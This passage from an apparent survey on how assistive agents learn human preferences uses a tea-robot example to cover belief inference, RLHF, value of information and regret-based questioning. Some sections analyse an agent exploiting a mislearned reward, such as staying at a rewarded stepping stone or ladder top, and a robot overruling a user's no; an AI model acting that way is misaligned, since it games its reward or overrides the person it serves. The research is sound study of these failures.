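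The correct reading can also help later. Suppose the gripper wears down until the top shelf works only 60% of the time. A robot that recorded that u was above 0.4 values plain tea at 0.7, so it now makes plain tea. A robot that assumed the user knew the true odds would have recorded that u was above 0.8, which is wrong for two thirds of the users who said no.

The robot often won't know b. If it considers beliefs of 80% and 40% equally likely, a no raises the probability of the 40% belief to three quarters, because people with that belief say no more often. Plain tea is then worth 0.75 on average, so the robot overrules the no, even when the user knows the odds and has a good reason to refuse. It should obey a no only if it gave the 40% belief a probability below one quarter before asking.

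### Learning what people believe from what they do

One way to estimate people's beliefs is to watch them act. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that actions that look like mistakes may be nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it. Its algorithm first observes someone doing tasks with known rewards and looks for beliefs under which those actions would make sense. It then uses these beliefs to work out what the person wants in other tasks.

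Observing a single known task isn't enough to work out what someone believes their actions will do. If they are always heading for the same target, their actions fit the belief that every action leads straight there. Observing several tasks rules out such explanations, because one set of beliefs has to account for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting the beliefs to results that some action could really produce.

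In one simulation, the user moved around a 7 by 7 grid with scrambled controls, so pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed the user understood the controls, but learned accurate rewards once it used the beliefs the algorithm had estimated. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

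Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The program then estimated where each player expected an action to take the craft and chose an action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

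Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that they estimated the players' beliefs accurately, but the help also slowed the craft by 30% on average. A slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes, and the researchers didn't test a version that only slowed the game. The game's physics also involves no chance, so the study shows little about beliefs about odds.

In the later paper *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot's behavior. In their user study, the robot's appearance gave people a false impression of it. Their method recovered what people wanted, while methods that ignored the false impression could get it completely wrong. In *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams*, Zhang warns that a robot may even learn the opposite of what people prefer. For example, someone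 who thinks the gripper can't hold a tin may give every trip to the top shelf a low rating, and the robot may conclude that they dislike good tea.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) report in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback* that people's feedback reflects their beliefs about how the environment works as well as what they want.

### What people think the agent can do

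Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent on people's choices between examples of behavior. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that these choices depend on how capable people think the agent is. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car drives badly, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff.

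In this model, the person imagines a policy that the agent will follow and judges each action by its advantage, which is how much better it is than what that policy would do on average in the same state. The person then chooses between recordings according to the noisy-rational model, with each recording's total discounted advantage as its value. A person with more faith in the agent imagines a better policy and is more willing to choose a risky action.

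Dandekar and colleagues define ideal beliefs as those that lead people to give the labels that train the best policy the agent could learn from the available recordings. If the agent can't become a perfect driver, it may be a mistake to label the recordings as though it could. They also show that if a person's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the nearest ideal belief by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ).

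The bound needs a stricter definition of ideal beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a state where the agent either wins 10 or loses 10. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose the agent will learn to win. A person who gives it a 49% chance of winning values the risky action at −0.18 and prefers the safe one. A belief slightly above 50% would produce the right label, so it counts as ideal, and the person's error is only about 0.18. The bound then limits the loss to 1.8, but the actual loss is 9. The proof works if ideal beliefs must also give the best policy's actual values, but then the person's error is 9.18 and the bound is very loose.

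The experiment tested the idea on a simulated 7 by 7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and simulated people labeled its behavior, assuming a rate of random moves that could be wrong. These are the average returns after training.

| Rate the labeler assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
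| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was a true rate of 0.1, where assuming no random moves worked better. Being closer to the truth didn't always help either. When the true rate was 0.5, labelers who assumed 0.1 did worse than those who assumed 0.

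The study with people used videos of a self-driving car. Some participants first saw the car driving well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues analyzed 46 from each group.

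Participants who had seen the car crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants said they were extremely confident in, so the effect on ordinary answers may be different.

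Participants described the car's driving less favorably after the crash video, which suggests that their beliefs about the car changed. The video may also have changed their values, because watching a crash may make people care more about safety without changing what they think this car can do.

### One answer, several explanations

The same ambiguity arises whenever an agent tries to learn beliefs and utilities from choices. Here are four users of the tea robot.

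| Chance the user believes | u | Shall I use the top shelf? | Plain tea for certain, or an 80% chance of good tea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | No | The gamble |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | No | Plain tea |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | Yes | Plain tea |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes | The gamble |

The question about the shelf can't distinguish a user who underestimates the robot from one who is happy with plain tea. Repeating it doesn't help, even if people sometimes make mistakes, because under the noisy-rational model the probability of a yes depends only on β(b − u). A user with b = 0.9 and u = 0.7 therefore says yes as often as one with b = 0.6 and u = 0.4.

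Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show more generally that behavior alone doesn't determine which part of it comes from a person's preferences and which from faulty reasoning, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. An agent therefore needs some assumption about people that it can't get from watching them.

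Assuming that people act sensibly on their beliefs helps, because it rules out explanations such as a person always picking what they like least. But all four users in the table act sensibly, so the robot needs more information to tell them apart. Reddy and colleagues get this information from tasks where they already know what the person wants.

The robot could create such a task with a bet. It could let the user choose between €5 if it gets the tin down safely and a 60% chance of €5. The prize is the same either way, so u has no effect on the choice, and a user who bets on the robot must think the robot's chance of success is above 60%. (This assumes that €5 is worth as much to someone whose teapot has just broken.) The robot could also ask how often the user expects it to succeed, though people may answer carelessly. Once the robot knows b, it can tell from the user's answer about the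 shelf whether u is above or below b.

Another approach is to let the user's beliefs be wrong and keep them apart from the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people judge a recording by what happens in it and by what they expect to happen next:

score = sum of the rewards in the recording + V(last state)

where V is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. The agent learns the rewards and V together. Someone choosing between two recordings of chess, for example, may prefer the one where a player captures the queen because they expect it to lead to a win. The agent can put this preference down to V, and it doesn't have to conclude that the person values captured queens for their own sake.

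In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, but one of them believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the other side. They made different choices, yet the method recovered the same rewards from both. The method needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than anyone would make for a household robot.

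Learning was faster when both recordings ended in the same state. V is then the same for both and cancels out, so false beliefs about the future don't affect the choice. The tea robot could show two recordings that both end with a clean kitchen after someone has drunk the tea. If one ended with the robot holding the good tin over the pot, the user would have to guess whether the robot was about to drop it.

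Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the rewards learned this way match the person's preferences. Their main theorem assumes the person expects the starting point to make no difference in the long run, so it doesn't directly cover someone who thinks a mistake, such as breaking a teapot, might be permanent.

### Should the robot tell the human the true odds?

If the robot knows the true odds, it can tell the user before asking. For example, it could say, "I get the tin down safely eight times in ten. Shall I use the top shelf?" Researchers in human-aware AI call this model reconciliation and use it to explain puzzling behavior.

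If the user accepts this figure, the answer is worth the full 0.02, as much as the lottery question. But people may not accept it completely. If a user starts at 40% and moves only halfway to the figure, to 60%, the answer is worth nothing, while an answer from a user who starts at 99% and moves halfway is worth about 0.015.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behavior between rounds of questions. They caution that explanations help only if people can understand them. A small number of demonstrations can also be misleading. If the robot demonstrates five attempts at the top shelf, there is a 33% chance that all five succeed, and the user may conclude that it never fails.

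With the lottery question, the robot doesn't have to persuade the user that it succeeds 80% of the time. The user only has to imagine a gamble with those odds. The robot also doesn't need to estimate b, as it would to correct its reading of an answer about the shelf. People do weigh stated odds in distorted ways, but they would do so even if the robot persuaded them of the true odds.

However, the description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the user. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, points out that people may base their judgments on facts that the agent's states leave out. For instance, a user may mind a broken teapot much more if it was a present. If the question mentions only "no tea", the answer won't reflect how much the user minds losing the teapot.

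The user may also be right about the odds. Perhaps they say 40% because they know the shelf wobbles. If the true chance is 40%, a robot that trusts its own figure and uses the top shelf gets 0.4, when plain tea would have given 0.5 on average. A lottery question wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the user never has to say how likely the robot is to succeed. It would therefore be sensible for the robot to ask about u with a lottery question and also ask the user how often they expect it to succeed. If their figure is very different from its own, the robot should find out why before it tries to correct them.

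### Means that look like ends

Even with the right odds, a robot can misread whether an answer is about a goal or a means to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

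Their paper shows how badly an agent can go wrong if it confuses the two. For example, an agent might move between a waiting state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a reward of, say, 200. When it tries to leave the waiting state, it has a 1% chance per step of reaching the stepping stone. From there it can go straight to the goal, and then it returns to the waiting state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step.

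Suppose the agent has learned a reward of 10 for the stepping stone because people were pleased to see the agent there. To the agent, staying on the stepping stone seems to earn 10 per step and completing the rounds about 2.06. It therefore stays put forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − m) × true reward + m × value

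where the value of a state includes the rewards that the person expects to follow, and m measures how far the agent confuses means with ends. The scale and the zero point don't matter. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck if m is more than about 1.5%. They also prove that a standard method of learning from choices can make the mistake completely. If people compare single steps and take the future into account, but the method assumes that they don't, it learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

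Something similar happened to an agent that Ibarz and others trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there and never got the key. Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of failure when the goal is hard to revisit and it is easy to stay at a step on the way. But they proved it only for their three-state example, and they think their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

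Confusing means with ends also makes the learned utilities depend on the user's false odds. A user who thinks the robot almost never drops things may assign a value of 0.99 to the robot picking up the good tin, because they expect good tea to follow. With the true odds, picking it up is worth only 0.8. A robot that records 0.99 as a reward for holding the tin has learned something false about what the user wants, and it could get this reward by holding the tin without ever making tea.

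Yes-or-no questions carry the same risk. The tourist, for example, calls the port necessary only because the ferry leaves from there. The tea robot can check for this by keeping the goal the same and changing the means, as in asking, "If the good leaves were on the bottom shelf, would you still want me to use the top one?"

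## Which question is worth asking, and when should the agent stop?

Every question takes some of the user's time, so the robot should compare what it can gain from the answer with what it costs to ask. The gain is the value of information:

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × EU(best action after that answer) − EU(best action now)

Howard (1966) set out this measure in *Information Value Theory*. He imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal any unknown fact, and asked how much a decision maker should pay for the service. This amount is the value of perfect information, and no other source of information about the same fact can be worth more. UBC Wiki gives the example of a sports bet. Someone who can't predict the result is probably best off not betting, so a reliable tip from a match fixer is worth all the profit the bettor could make from it.

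In the tea example, where every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, asking the lottery question with the true 80% raised the robot's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.82. Learning u exactly would raise it no further, because the user's answer already shows which shelf is better for them.

Perfect information about u is therefore worth 0.02, so no question about how much the user likes plain tea can be worth more.

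Knowing in advance whether the tin will fall would be more useful. The robot could then make good tea in the 80% of cases where the tin stays up and plain tea in the rest, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. That information is worth 0.1, five times as much as knowing u, but the user can't provide it. The robot might gain more from looking closely at the shelf than from asking the user anything.

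An answer can't lower the robot's expected utility on average if the robot still has the same actions available, updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof. The intuition is that the robot can always ignore what it hears. Wrong odds made it lose 0.06 earlier only because it obeyed the answer.

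### A full bit of information can be worth nothing

Suppose the robot changes the odds in the lottery question and asks, "Would you rather have plain tea for certain, or a 50% chance of good tea?" Half of users choose each. Those who choose plain tea have a u between 0.5 and 1, so plain tea is worth 0.75 to them on average. That is less than 0.8, so the robot uses the top shelf. It also uses the top shelf for those who choose the gamble. Neither answer changes what the robot does, so the question is worth nothing.

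But the 50% question is the most informative one available. Researchers measure information in bits, and a question with two equally likely answers gives us one bit.

| Chance of good tea in the question | Information in the answer, in bits | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.015 |

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. Here, such a system would start with the 50% question. If the user chose the gamble, it would then ask about a 25% chance, and that answer can't affect the choice of shelf either.

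Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when the agent's task is to assign a probability to each possibility and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Information gain therefore suits an agent whose job is to describe the user more than it suits the robot, whose job is to make tea.

The value of a question also depends on the decision the robot faces. If the gripper wears out and the robot succeeds with the top shelf only half the time, both shelves have an expected utility of 0.5. The answer to the 50% question then shows the robot which shelf is better for this user and raises its expected utility to 0.625, so a question that was worth nothing before is now worth 0.125.

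### When should the robot stop asking?

One rule can now replace the stopping conditions of the deterministic algorithm. The robot should keep asking as long as the best question is worth more than the burden of answering it. The burden has to be in the same units as the utilities. A burden of 0.01 means that answering is as bad for the user as losing a hundredth of the difference between good tea and no tea. If the burden of the 80% question is less than 0.02, the robot should ask it. If the burden of every question is more than 0.02, the robot can tell from the value of perfect information alone that it should act at once.

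Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm stops when the agent is certain that it can or can't satisfy the user. In both cases no further answer can change the outcome, so every question is worth 0 and the new rule stops too. But the new rule can also stop while a lot is still uncertain. After a user has chosen the 80% gamble over plain tea, u could be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and the tin could still fall. The robot should stop asking anyway, because it would use the top shelf for any u in that range.

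The old algorithm could also report that no plan existed. Under the new rule, the robot can do this only if "tell the user and do nothing" is one of its actions, with its own utility. If the user could fetch the good leaves themselves, and would value the tea at 0.9 after subtracting the effort, the robot should suggest this instead of risking the pot.

A question's value also depends on the later decisions it improves. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the 80% question isn't worth asking for one cup of tea. But if the robot will make tea every morning and the user's tastes don't change, the answer is worth 0.02 per cup, and its total value exceeds the penalty by the third cup. A robot that expects its gripper to wear down has a reason to measure u more precisely than today's choice requires.

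### Choosing the question

*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) presents a method for choosing questions by their value of information. The method starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions, which a program might learn from the answers of similar people. At each step, the program asks the lottery question with the highest value of information and updates the distribution. It stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold.

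This expected loss is the same as the value of perfect information, so the program stops when even perfect information would help little. That isn't quite the same as stopping when no question is worth the trouble of asking, since perfect information may still be valuable when each available question is nearly worthless.

The method depends heavily on the prior. If a robot's prior wrongly rules out values of u above 0.8, the robot will never ask and so will never discover the mistake. Choosing without a trustworthy prior requires a different criterion.

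Instead of posing lotteries, the agent can offer a menu. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) have the user pick a favorite from a small set of options. They score a set S by the expected utility of the user's pick:

E[max u(x) over all x in S]

For the menu "try the top shelf" and "make plain tea", this is 0.82, the same as with perfect information about u.

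If people choose without error, the best menu to offer as a final recommendation is provably also the best single menu question. Using a menu as a question is never worse than using it as a recommendation, because the robot can give users what they picked. No question can beat the best recommendation either, because if the robot would respond to each pick with a better option, it could have put those options on the menu from the start and let the user choose among them. Finding the best menu can take a lot of computation, but adding one option at a time, always the one that raises the score most, gets at least 63% of the best possible score.

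Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) extend menu questions to MDPs in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. The agent knows how its actions work but is unsure of the user's rewards. If it can ask the user to choose among k alternatives of any kind, it loses nothing by considering only menus of k policies. Their method builds a good menu without listing every policy the agent could follow.

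People may find it hard to compare whole policies, so Zhang and colleagues also convert the menu into a choice between trajectories. In the tea example, this would defeat the purpose of the question, because a recording of one successful trip to the top shelf doesn't show the risk.

### Two questions that are useful only together

The rule so far looks only one question ahead, which can make the agent stop too early. Suppose the robot knows that a user would pour plain tea away, so its best option is the top shelf, worth 0.8. A ready-made mixture of mint and honey on the bottom shelf is worth 1 to a user who likes both flavors and 0 to anyone else. The user likes each flavor with probability 1/2, independently of the other.

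If the robot asks about mint and the user says yes, the mixture is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot still uses the top shelf. Asking only about mint is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true of asking only about honey. But a robot that asks both questions can identify the quarter of users who like the mixture. Each of them gains 0.2, so the two questions together are worth 0.05. If asking a question subtracts 0.01, the robot can ask about mint first, and about honey only if the user says yes. This subtracts 0.015 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.035. A robot that follows the one-step rule misses this gain because it asks neither question.

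A single question, "Do you like both mint and honey?", would solve this problem for 0.01. Goal-alignment querying asks about one fluent at a time, so it can't combine questions this way.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole conversation as one planning problem. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent's possible actions are its questions and its final decisions. If b is what the agent currently believes about the user, the value of being in that position is the larger of two numbers:

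- the expected utility of the best final decision, given b;
- the highest value, over all questions, of −cost + Σ P(answer) × V(b after that answer).

The one-step rule assumes that the agent will act right after the answer. Boutilier's V allows for further questions, so the value of the question about mint includes making the question about honey worthwhile. Tulli and colleagues' query MDP also plans the whole conversation, but it minimizes the cost of reaching a fixed stopping condition, whereas Boutilier's agent can weigh the cost of another question against how much the answer might improve its decision.

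Standard POMDP methods can't solve this problem exactly, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and a lottery question can state any odds. Boutilier uses approximations. Even with a short list of questions, the amount of computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With ten yes-or-no questions, it has to consider 20 combinations of question and answer to look one step ahead, and 5,760 to look three steps ahead.

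Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, tested how much looking one step ahead can cost. Their assistant proposes changes to a design, such as a piece of code, and the user accepts or rejects each one. Users find large changes harder to check, so they may reject a good proposal. In the main test, the odds of acceptance are

exp(κ × (gain in value − ρ × distance²))

where distance measures the size of the change, ρ is the user's difficulty in checking changes, and κ is how decisively they respond. The assistant has to learn ρ and κ as well as what the user wants.

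The assistant learns most about ρ from proposals the user will probably reject, so it will never make them if it only tries to get its next proposal accepted. For example, with κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a gain equal to the distance, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. The response is most informative at a size of about 3, where the user rejects the change about 83% of the time.

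In one test, the assistant could make two proposals. The user preferred one of two goals, which was worth 5, while the other was worth 4. Each goal had an intermediate step, worth 1 if it led to the preferred goal and −3 if it didn't. To an assistant that didn't know the user's preference, a goal was worth 4.5 on average and a step was worth −1. The assistant learns much more about the preference by proposing a step, because users usually reject a step toward the wrong goal but tend to accept either goal.

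| Planner | Reached the preferred goal | Average final value |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 55.0% | 4.53 |
| Two steps ahead, with beliefs held fixed | 55.5% | 4.54 |
| Two steps ahead, with beliefs updated after each imagined response | 81.5% | 4.73 |
| Knows the user's preference | 99.5% | 4.98 |

The planner in the second row considers what it will propose next but not what it will have learned by then, so it gains almost nothing from the extra step. The best planner without inside knowledge always proposed an intermediate step first, and the others never did. Its success rate is much higher, but its value is only about 0.2 higher, because missing the preferred goal lowers the value by just 1.

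In the main test, with longer routes to four goals, the two-step planner succeeded 51.5% of the time when changes were hard to check, compared with 21.5% for the better one-step planner. When changes were easier to check, planning two steps ahead did not improve the results. The simulated users followed exactly the response model that the planner assumed, so its advantage would probably be smaller with real users.

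### Language models that ask questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the one-step rule to assistants built on language models. Their program, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights each one. For every candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer under each guess, updates the weights, and estimates how well it could then do the task. It asks the best question if the average result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the result it expects from acting at once.

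One test involved cooking in a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the score was the share the assistant satisfied. When REVOIR could learn from examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asks, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

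Each question lowered REVOIR's score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. It therefore stopped only when the expected gain from another answer was almost zero, yet it missed 44% of new users' preferences. The assistant that always asks did no better, so the difficulty may be more in using the answers than in getting them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous factual questions. They ran the same program with each criterion and penalized messages over a word limit. These are some of the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, with correctness scored from 0 to 1.

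| Method | Average questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information, low word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| Information gain, low word limit | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Value of information, high word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, high word limit | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Ask until uncertainty falls below a threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| The language model decides for itself | 3.80 | 0.541 |

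Value of information did better than information gain at all seven word limits tested. The differences are small, but a model that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. The last row is less favorable to REVOIR, which scored 0.544 with about as many questions as the model that decided for itself. The best of 20 attempts by that model scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any word limit, but used much more computation.

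### Robots that ask what you mean

*MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) applies the one-step rule to a robot that receives a spoken instruction with a pointing gesture. The robot estimates the probability that the person means each object. The expected reward for acting immediately is the probability of the most likely object times the reward for success. The robot may ask one yes-or-no question, for example about the object's color or position, if asking would raise the expected reward by more than the penalty for asking.

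In one trial, the two most likely bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot keeps only the most likely candidates that together cover at least 90% of the probability, so after rescaling, these two have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. If success is worth 1, a question that tells them apart is worth 0.43. After the answer, the robot assigns a probability of 1 to one bottle, even though its original estimate left a 5% chance that the person meant neither.

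Across eight tasks with three runs each, asking raised the number of runs with a successful plan from 20 (83.3%) to 22 (91.7%), which could easily be luck. Combining speech with gesture mattered far more, as the robot succeeded in fewer than half the runs when it used only speech or only gesture.

The rule assumes that the robot always succeeds if it reaches for the right object. Suppose instead that it had only one try, and that it could lift the likelier bottle only half the time but could always lift the other. Reaching for the likelier bottle would be worth 0.28 and reaching for the other 0.43, so without asking, the robot should reach for the less likely one. The value of the question would fall from 0.43 to 0.28, because knowing that the person wants the likelier bottle doesn't help the robot lift it.

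In *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026), an agent asks about unfamiliar objects in its surroundings, for example whether one brings a reward or blocks the way. The agent builds a tree of possible answers. It stops splitting a branch when the best action's lead over the next best is large compared with the uncertainty about the best action's value. A language model then merges branches that have the same best action and writes a yes-or-no question meant to reveal as much as possible about which action is best.

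Information about the best action is a better target than information about everything unknown. In the tea example, the 80% question provides 0.72 bits about which shelf is best, and the 50% question provides only 0.24. But this measure doesn't account for how much is at stake, so the 50% question still gets a positive score even though it is worth nothing.

The test for when to stop could also go wrong when outcomes are uncertain. The top shelf is worth 0.8 whatever u is, so the value of the best action is certain and the agent would ask nothing. It would miss the 0.02 because all the uncertainty is about the alternative. In practice, a neural network estimates the uncertainty from the spread of possible returns, which seems to include the chance that the tin falls. The agent might then question the user because the shelf is risky, even when no answer could make it safer.

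In a modified version of Pacman, MINT scored 434.9 on average (standard deviation 32.1) and asked 6.8 questions. Another agent, which asked an expert what to do whenever it was uncertain, scored 422.1 (standard deviation 24.7) and asked 27.1 questions. The scores hardly differ, but MINT needed only a quarter of the questions. The best agent that couldn't ask scored 325.0. In a simulated rescue mission, MINT saved a hidden victim in 95% of runs, while language models that planned without asking did so in at most 11%. That comparison mainly shows that the answers were useful, and gives little evidence of how well MINT chose its questions.

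### Learning what someone wants by acting

If the user can correct a mistake, the agent may do better to act first and learn from the correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count what the agent can expect to achieve after a correction as part of the value of acting. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR reached a correctness of 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to reach 0.58. This strategy would suit the tea robot if a falling tin did no damage, but not if a fragile teapot could break before the user corrected the robot.

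An agent can also learn by watching the person work. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) treats the person's goal as the hidden state of a POMDP, a type of problem researchers later called a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant chooses helpful actions, such as opening a door, to reduce the expected cost of the whole task. A question would be one more action in this model, with a cost and an answer that changes the assistant's beliefs about the goal.

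Fern and colleagues argue that simple one-step methods are good enough for many such tasks. Their assistant saved users substantial effort in tests in two game-like environments. Looking only one step ahead matters less here than in a conversation, because the person keeps working and reveals more about the goal whether or not the assistant planned for it.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the robot create situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. In a cooking task with 30 possible recipes, the robot first does jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. This leaves the person with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. The tea robot could do the same by boiling the water and waiting to see which tin the user takes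 out.

In the cooking simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither partner wasted any.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Favor common jobs and revealing moments | 0.70 |
| Maximize information gain | 7.02 |
| Seek revealing moments but ignore earlier steps | 9.46 |
| Help with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The method that maximized information gain also got some credit for useful work, but it often chose ingredients for the wrong recipe. The robot may learn something by fetching an onion, but it wastes a step if the person is making a smoothie. The successful robot avoided most of this waste by choosing actions that would help with whichever recipe the person had in mind.

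Ghose and colleagues weighted useful work and information by hand, at 1 and 10. If the agent instead had a utility for finishing the meal and a penalty for each step, the value of information would determine this balance, and the balance would change if wasted steps were penalized more heavily.

The five systems from 2026 differ in who provided the answers and in whether chance affected the results.

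| System | Who answered or took part | Did actions have uncertain outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Language models playing users | The formal model allows them, but the tests were about uncertainty over the user's wishes |
| MIGU, by Lu and colleagues | A person with a real robot, but no participant study | The rule for asking assumes success with the right object |
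| MINT, by Fang and colleagues | A language model with full knowledge of the task | Yes, some of the unknown objects had random effects |
| Proposals, by Zhu and colleagues | Simulated users | Users responded at random, but each response had a certain result |
| Revealing moments, by Ghose and colleagues | Simulated people, and a researcher in the trials with real robots | No in the cooking task |

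## What can the agent do without a trustworthy prior over the human's utilities?

The robot could work out what a question was worth only because it assumed that every u between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If it has no good grounds for this or any other prior, it still knows that u lies between 0 and 1. It can choose the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best action across all values of u in that range.

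Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. Let R be the set of reward functions that fit everything the agent knows about the user, and let V(π, r) be the value of policy π under reward function r. Then

regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

maximum regret(π) = max over r in R of regret(π, r)

minimax regret = min over π of maximum regret(π)

If a policy has a maximum regret of 0.1, no other policy can be more than 0.1 better for the user, whichever reward function in R they have.

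| Choice | Regret if u = 0 | Regret if u = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top shelf | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bottom shelf | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Top shelf with probability 0.8, otherwise bottom | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

If the robot must pick one shelf, it should use the top one, but it can do slightly better by choosing at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a similar example about worst-case value, where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which. A coin flip guarantees an average of 1/2, while a fixed choice guarantees only 0. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that the minimax-regret policy also randomizes when a treatment might help or harm.

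But 0.16 is an average over the robot's random choice. The robot makes plain tea one time in five, and a user with u = 0 then loses 0.8.

### Questions that reduce regret

A lottery question at 80% reduces maximum regret to zero, because either answer shows which shelf is better. A question at 50% may help much less. A user who chooses plain tea could have any u from 0.5 to 1, so the top shelf still has a maximum regret of 0.2.

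Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this approach to MDPs. Their agent knows the transition probabilities, and for each action in each state it has a lower and an upper limit on the reward. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret by alternating between two steps:

1. Find the best policy against a short list of cases, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy.
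2. Find the case in which this policy loses most. If the loss is larger than step 1 allowed for, add the case to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the tea example, the robot might start with plain tea. Plain tea loses most against the top shelf when u is 0, so the robot adds that case to its list and switches to the top shelf. The top shelf loses most against plain tea when u is 1, so the robot adds that case too. With both cases on the list, the best policy is the 80% mixture, which loses at most 0.16 in every case.

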